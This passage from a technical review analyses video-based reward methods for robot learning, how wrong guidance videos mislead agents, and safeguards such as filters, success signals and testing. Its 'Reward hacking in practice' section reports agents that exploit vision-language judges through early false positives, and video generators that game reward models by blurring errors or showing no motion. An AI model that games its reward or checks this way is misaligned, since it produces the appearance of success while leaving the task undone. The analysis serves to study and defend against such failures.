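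Finishing the task yields much more reward, at least 2.6 per step including the final bonus. An agent that has never finished hasn't encountered this reward, which is one reason TeViR needs its exploration bonus. Wrong guidance makes the problem worse, because if the arm can't match frame 5 or the final frame, waiting at frame 4 may be the behaviour with the highest reward available.

Ending the episode as soon as the task succeeds can also discourage the agent from finishing. With 200 steps left, it would give up about 270 in reward it could have collected by waiting. A designer who uses a reward like TeViR's should therefore let the episode continue after success or make the final bonus large enough to compensate.

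DEG's coarse reward avoids most of this because it depends on the *change* in similarity, so gains and losses cancel if the arm moves back and forth in front of the same target.

This resembles *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). One of their examples is a simulated bicycle whose rider earned a reward for moving towards a goal but paid no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

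γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long episode, the discounted sum of these rewards approaches −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Adding them therefore doesn't change which policy is best for the original task, but it can help the agent find that policy sooner.

DEG's coarse reward looks like potential-based shaping with Φ equal to 100 times the similarity to the target, but it leaves out the discount factor γ. With DEG's discount of 0.98, the coarse reward can be rewritten as

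100·S(t) − 100·S(t − 1) = [0.98 · 100·S(t) − 100·S(t − 1)] + 2·S(t)

where S(t) is the similarity at step t. The part in brackets is exact shaping. The remainder is an extra reward of up to 2 per step for resembling the target, and this part can change which policy is best. It is small compared with the default reward of 10 for success in DEG+.

The moving target departs further from exact shaping. Suppose the agent reaches a similarity of 0.88 to frame 5, so the target moves to frame 9, to which the agent's similarity is only 0.70. Exact shaping would subtract about 18 from the reward for this drop. DEG doesn't, so the agent can earn that 18 again on its way to frame 9. The agent therefore gains by following the video, but it can't do so endlessly because the target never moves backwards within an episode.

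Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy for an existing reward stays the best. Without that reward, exact shaping gives every policy the same total, so the agent has no reason to open the drawer rather than leave it shut. DEG can teach a task without a success signal only because its reward breaks this guarantee and favours some policies over others, so it can also teach the wrong task if the video is wrong.

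Liu and colleagues base DEG's fine reward on matches with later and later frames, not on changes in similarity, to stop the agent from "slacking off" by repeating the same ones. This rule works against repetition, but it makes a false match with a late frame harmful. If an early camera image exceeds the threshold for frame 240, the agent gets a reward of 240 at once and can no longer earn anything for frames 1 to 239.

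Discounting can make a false match worth almost as much as following the video. An agent that closely matched every tenth frame of a 250-frame video would earn 3,250 in total, but at one frame per step, this is worth only about 235 when discounted to the first step. A false match with frame 240 at step 5 is worth about 217 and takes far less skill. At two frames per step, following the video would be worth about 710, so an agent that can already do the task quickly has less to gain from the shortcut.

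False matches should be rare with DEG's own encoder, though they would probably be common with DINOv3. But a good encoder doesn't help if the video itself is flawed. If the robot barely moves in a guidance video, every frame resembles the starting image, so the agent could match a late frame at the first step and collect a large reward for doing nothing.

### Reward hacking in practice

Agents have learned to exploit a closely related kind of reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained an agent using only the judgements of a vision-language model, which received the instruction and images of the attempt and classified the task as complete or incomplete. On a Meta-World assembly task, the reward from the model rose during training, but the agent never completed the task in five runs. The model often reported success too early, for example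 when the arm had only picked up the part, and the agent learned to produce these false positives.

This model judges videos rather than generating them, so the result isn't direct evidence about TeViR or DEG. It is more relevant to VLMeg's success check, although VLMeg supplies its model with reference images from the guidance video. TeViR's bonus for the final frame could fail in a similar way if an unfinished task looks enough like a finished one.

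Other recent examples come from training video generators with rewards. *CoRe* (2026) fine-tuned a small version of Wan2.1 to score well with a fixed reward model. The reward rose from 0.40 to 0.86 while the videos lost detail and got worse. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing videos that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, and it settled on a kind that scored high regardless of quality.

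In *Wan-R1* (2026), a generator was trained to show the solution to a maze, with a vision-language model as the judge. It learned to make videos of a figure moving confidently along a plausible but incorrect path. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found four recurring ways that generators of robot videos exploited their reward during training: hiding physical errors behind blur, shadows or other objects; showing little or no movement; simplifying the background; and appearing to follow the prompt while breaking physical laws. The lack of movement closely resembles the motionless arms in VIPER.

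In all of these cases, the reward model was reliable on some videos, but the agent shifted towards producing others. Methods that use a video model as a simulator have a similar problem. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in situations the agent reaches only after its policy has changed. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds that prediction errors can accumulate during simulated practice and mislead the agent. A frozen video-score reward has the same problem with policy changes, because the agent keeps producing footage that is new to the model.

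A robot probably has fewer ways to exploit this than a video generator. A generator can change any pixel, so it can alter the lighting and the background, whereas a robot can only change the picture by moving itself and the objects it can reach. For example, a robot can't blur the camera image to hide a missed grasp, but it could block the lens with its arm.

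## How can wrong guidance be caught or contained?

An agent can learn through practice that a drawer doesn't open by itself, but not that the guidance video showed the wrong drawer. Something other than the video-matching reward has to catch that mistake. A designer can try to prevent it with a better prompt, reject the faulty video, add a success signal during training, or check for its effects when testing the trained policy. The evidence for some of these safeguards is thin, and Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues list verification among the most pressing gaps between video prediction and dependable robot control.

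### Rules in the prompt

Liu and colleagues wrote 16 Meta-World prompts for DEG. At least eight include a rule that the object stays still until the arm touches it, while most of the others include only a request for motion that follows "logical physics". The rule is in the prompt for pressing a button from above but not in the one for the ordinary button task. Comparing videos from these two tasks could have provided a rough test of the rule, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the button moves too early in either set.

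The fine-tuning also makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. All the expert videos for a task come with the same prompt, so the generator may treat the whole prompt as a label for the task, in which case the sentence about contact would make little difference. A direct test would generate videos from the same starting images with and without the sentence, and count how often the object moves too early. If the rule cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 videos with the sentence and 200 without would be enough to detect the change reliably. At DreamGen's rate of 20 processor-minutes per clip, generating all 400 would take about 133 hours on one processor.

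A rule also has to be true of the environment. In Meta-World's door-closing task, the door swings back slightly by itself at the start, so a blanket rule that nothing moves before contact would be false. Liu and colleagues describe this swing in the prompt.

Patel, Mohan and colleagues (2025) recommend much simpler prompts in *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations*. In their method, RIGVid, a robot arm copies an object's motion from a generated video, usually made with the commercial model Kling. They got the most reliable videos from short prompts, uncluttered scenes, fairly large objects, one obvious task and an instruction to avoid fast motion. They don't measure the effect of each recommendation, and the advice may not suit a generator fine-tuned on long prompts.

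### Asking a vision-language model

RIGVid also checks each video before the robot uses it. It stacks four evenly spaced frames into one image and asks a vision-language model whether a visible hand carries out the instruction. The model is GPT-4o according to the main text and o1 according to the appendix. If the answer is no, RIGVid generates another video, up to five in total. If all five fail, the robot uses the last one.

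The table shows the results for Kling 1.6. Each success rate comes from ten attempts by a physical arm.

| Task | Videos that passed | Correlation with human ratings | Success with unfiltered videos | Success with filtered videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water on a plant | 83% | 0.91 | 80% | 100% |
| Lift a lid | 66% | 0.91 | 60% | 80% |
| Place a spatula in a pan | 55% | 0.91 | 50% | 90% |
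| Sweep trash into a dustpan | 45% | 0.66 | 20% | 70% |

Filtering raised the number of successes in 40 attempts from 21 to 34, about as many as with videos of real people doing the tasks. After filtering, the content of the videos was no longer the main cause of failure. In one of the six remaining failures, the object slipped out of the gripper. Patel and colleagues attribute the other five to errors in estimating depth, which also occurred with real videos.

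The figures also suggest that a wrong video nearly always made the robot fail. In the spatula task, 55% of the videos passed the filter, and the robot succeeded with 90% of those. If it failed with all the rejected videos, its success rate without filtering should be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 50%, which is what Patel and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 83% for pouring, 53% for lifting and 32% for sweeping, reasonably close to the measured rates given only ten attempts each. A robot that copies a video without practising has little chance to overcome the video's mistakes. An agent that learns from many videos should tolerate an occasional bad one, so it would probably gain less from the filter, but this experiment doesn't test that.

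The robot also succeeded more often with better video generators. Videos from Sora, OpenAI's video model, failed the filter every time, and the robot never succeeded with them. Kling 1.5 did better, but its pass rate ranged from 53% for pouring to 2% for sweeping. At a pass rate of 2%, all five attempts fail about 90% of the time if they are independent, so the robot would usually follow the fifth video even though the filter had rejected it. With Kling 1.6's pass rate of 45%, this would happen about 5% of the time. Stopping after the fifth rejection would be safer.

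Ordinary measures of video quality couldn't replace the filter. One of them, which scores how well a video matches its text, gave Sora's videos 21.42 and real human demonstrations 21.57, although none of Sora's videos passed the filter. Across the four tasks, the measure's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.34, compared with 0.84 for the vision-language model.

Most of the filter's mistakes were rejections of usable videos, which only meant generating another. However, many of the bad videos were easy to recognise because nothing happened in them. A drawer that starts to move a few frames too early is much harder to catch. In a five-second clip, the filter's four frames, spread from beginning to end, are about 1.7 seconds apart, and the filter is asked about the task, not the physics. Yang, Ni and colleagues found that vision-language models do worst on brief geometric errors, such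 as one object passing through another's surface.

A geometric check could catch some of these errors. *GenVid2Robot* (2026) treats a generated video as an uncertain guess about motion and tests whether that motion is consistent with a rigid object before turning it into robot commands. Such a test should detect a drawer that bends or stretches, but a drawer that slides open untouched could still pass because it moves like a rigid object.

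### Can a generator recognise its own mistakes?

HA-Scorer, from *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), rates a generated video using the generator's own probability for that video, so it needs no second model. VIPER similarly uses a video model's probability for an agent's footage.

Their generators use *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. The model learns a velocity that gradually carries random noise to a finished video. HA-Scorer runs this process backwards, from the compressed video z₀ to a noise image z₁, and calculates

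−log p(z₀ | c) = −log φ(z₁) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(zₜ, t, c) dt

Here c is the prompt and starting image, φ is the probability density of the noise, and v is the velocity. The term ∇·v measures how quickly neighbouring videos spread apart on their way to noise. The more they spread, the more probability the model had concentrated around the original video. A low result therefore means that the video is probable under the model.

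Calculating the spread exactly would take too much computation. HA-Scorer estimates it by nudging the video in two random directions and measuring how the velocity changes. With the default settings, this takes 48 runs of the network per video.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues generated eight videos for each scene with Wan2.2 and used each scoring method to choose one. They rated the chosen videos on Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with real recordings and has a maximum score of 100. Random choice scored 26.4, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 28.2. HA-Scorer, which uses the generator's own probability, scored 30.9. WMReward, which measures how far a video departs from a separate model's predictions, scored 30.5. The generator's probability is therefore useful for choosing among its videos, though its lead over WMReward is small and even the chosen videos are far from matching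 the recordings.

A generator's own probability score can reveal some of its mistakes but not others, depending on their cause. Zheng, Wu and colleagues give the example of a ball that suddenly jumps to another place although the model assigns a higher probability to continuous motion. HA-Scorer can detect this kind of accident because the resulting video has a low probability. But a model may also assign a high probability to a ball that bounces higher each time without any added energy, and its score won't expose that error.

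For a robot, the second kind is more dangerous because it is more likely to recur. If a generator shows the bottom drawer opening whenever a cup stands in front of the top one, it probably assigns that video a high likelihood, so all eight candidates may show the wrong drawer. HA-Scorer will still choose one, because it ranks videos and doesn't reject any.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues warn that their approach may suppress rare but physically valid outcomes. Like VIPER, it might also favour videos in which the robot hardly moves. Adding a check of the task, like RIGVid's, would address that problem. They ran no robot experiments. The approach could also require considerable computation, since eight candidates per episode would raise the earlier estimate for DEG's video generation from 28 processor-days to 224.

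The same paper introduces HA-Sampler, which works during video generation. It repeatedly refines the video towards what is likely under the generator and uses WMReward's surprise score to steer it towards more plausible motion. This raised Wan2.2's Physics-IQ score from 26.3 to 28.4, and choosing among eight such videos with HA-Scorer raised it to 32.3. The outside model can correct errors that are likely under the generator, but only if it doesn't make the same errors.

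### A success signal during training

If a wrong video gets past these checks, a signal for success at the real task can still limit the damage. In Chen and colleagues' TeViR+, the environment's success signal replaces TeViR's bonus for the final frame. TeViR's agents practised for twice as many steps as TeViR+'s, but still learned less steadily and fell short of 100% success on several tasks, including pressing a button and closing a window. The unequal training makes the size of the success signal's benefit hard to judge, although the extra steps favoured TeViR.

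Chen and colleagues attribute Diffusion Reward's collapse on the door-closing task to the lack of a success signal, without which they consider the entropy reward unstable. The exploration bonus may also have contributed, because it shrinks as closed doors become familiar. With no reward for success, the agent could then have had more incentive to try something else than to keep closing the door. This result comes from three training runs on one task, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is.

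A success signal has to be large enough to outweigh the wrong guidance. In the earlier drawer example, TeViR gave a reward of 2.7 per step for opening the wrong drawer shown in the video and 1.0 for opening the right one. TeViR+ moves the final bonus of 1 from the wrong drawer to the right one, so the rewards become 1.7 and 2.0. The right drawer's reward is now higher, but by only 0.3 per step. If it had been 0.6 before the bonus instead of 1.0, the wrong drawer's reward would still be slightly higher.

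The default settings of DEG+ seem to offer less protection. Suppose an agent follows a video of the wrong drawer at two frames per step and closely matches every tenth frame. Discounted to the first step, its fine rewards total about 710, including about 430 from after frame 100. If an agent instead opens the right drawer at step 125 and receives the success reward of 10 at every later step, those success rewards total at most 40, discounted the same way. Even with the weight of 100 that Liu and colleagues use for the assembly task, they would total at most 400. DEG+ worked well in their tests, presumably because most of the videos showed the right task, but its success signal might not correct a generator that is consistently wrong.

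The signal also concerns only the result. The environment records a success even if the arm slaps the door shut, scrapes its gripper across the table, or knocks over a cup on the way. Discounting discourages delay but not force, so limits on speed and force have to come from the robot's controller or from separate penalties.

On a physical robot, the success signal can itself be wrong. If an image classifier like the one in TeViR+'s physical tests misclassified 2% of images as successes, an agent that never completed the task would still receive about two false rewards per 100 steps, and could learn to seek out the positions that produce them.

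### Human help and automatic judges

People can stop a robot before it damages something, and their corrections also show it what to do. The physical tests of TeViR+ and DEG+ both let people step in during training. In the DEG+ tests, Liu and colleagues trained the robot to stack cubes and put a banana on a plate, with at most 25,000 steps per task. At ten steps per second, that is about 42 minutes of movement, short enough for someone to watch all of it.

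The person had to intervene less often with DEG's guidance than with the success signal alone. Liu and colleagues noticed that the robot earned DEG's reward very often while a person was helping, which suggests that DEG was rewarding good behaviour. An unusually high intervention rate could therefore be a warning that the guidance is wrong. But human help can hide faulty guidance, because the robot may learn the task from the corrections. These tests don't show how the same robots would have done without supervision.

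A vision-language model can judge whether an agent has succeeded when no person is watching. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced a reward model of this kind for robots, RoboReward, in 2026. Liu and colleagues write that large reward models perform remarkably well but either suffer from reward hacking or need massive amounts of human annotation and computing.

Suppose a judge recognises a share a of all successes and wrongly accepts a share b of all failures. If the robot's true success rate is s, the judge reports

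reported rate = a · s + b · (1 − s)

If a judge accepts 90% of successes (a = 0.90) and 10% of failures (b = 0.10), a robot that succeeds 60% of the time gets a reported rate of 58%, which is close enough for most purposes. A robot that never succeeds gets 10%. The true rate is (reported rate − b) / (a − b), but this correction works only if a and b were measured on similar attempts. Training changes the attempts, since an agent rewarded by the judge can learn to produce the failures it accepts, as happened in the assembly task of Gumbsch and colleagues.

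### Testing the trained policy

The final safeguard is to test the policy on the real task and measure success without using the guidance video. If the video shows a robot opening the wrong drawer, a test based on similarity to the video would give full marks to a policy that copies the mistake. The vision-language model that filtered the videos is also a poor choice for measuring success, because it may miss the same mistake again.

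Patel and colleagues had people judge RIGVid's attempts using fixed criteria, though they suggest that a vision-language model could easily do this instead. Human judgement doesn't help much if the criterion is too loose. In their pouring task, an attempt counted as a success if the watering can's spout ended above the plant, whether or not any water came out.

RIGVid also monitors the object while the robot moves. If the object strays more than 3 centimetres or 20 degrees from the planned motion, the robot returns to the last point it reached successfully and tries again. This can correct a slip or a push, but it also brings the robot back to the plan when the plan is wrong.

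A small test can miss a serious fault. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the policy always fails when a cup stands in front of the drawer, and 5% of scenes have a cup there, 20 randomly chosen tests have a 36% chance of including no such scene. It therefore makes sense to run separate tests on the kinds of scene where the generator made mistakes or the filter rejected many videos.

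### How many wrong videos get past a filter?

Suppose 20 out of every 100 guidance videos are wrong. A filter catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the good ones. It then accepts 6 wrong videos and 72 good ones, so the share of accepted videos that are wrong is

6 / (6 + 72) = 7.7%

If DEG needs 2,000 guidance videos for a task, about 154 of them would still be wrong after filtering, compared with 400 without the filter. The generator would have to make about 2,560 videos for 2,000 to be accepted. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the share of wrong videos to 2.7% if the two filters made their mistakes independently, but two vision-language models that look at the same four frames probably don't.

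The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right. Suppose instead that the generator is always wrong when a cup stands in front of the top drawer, and always right otherwise. If 20% of the episodes start with the cup there, and the method keeps generating until the filter accepts a video, those episodes all end up with a wrong video, and the share of wrong guidance is still 20%.

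Skipping an episode after a rejection brings the share back down to 7.7%, but every accepted video of a scene with the cup is still wrong, so the agent can still learn to open the wrong drawer there. The filter rejects 70% of the videos with the cup and only 10% of the others, so a designer who tracks rejections by scene could notice the difference and add expert videos that show the right drawer opening with a cup in front of it.
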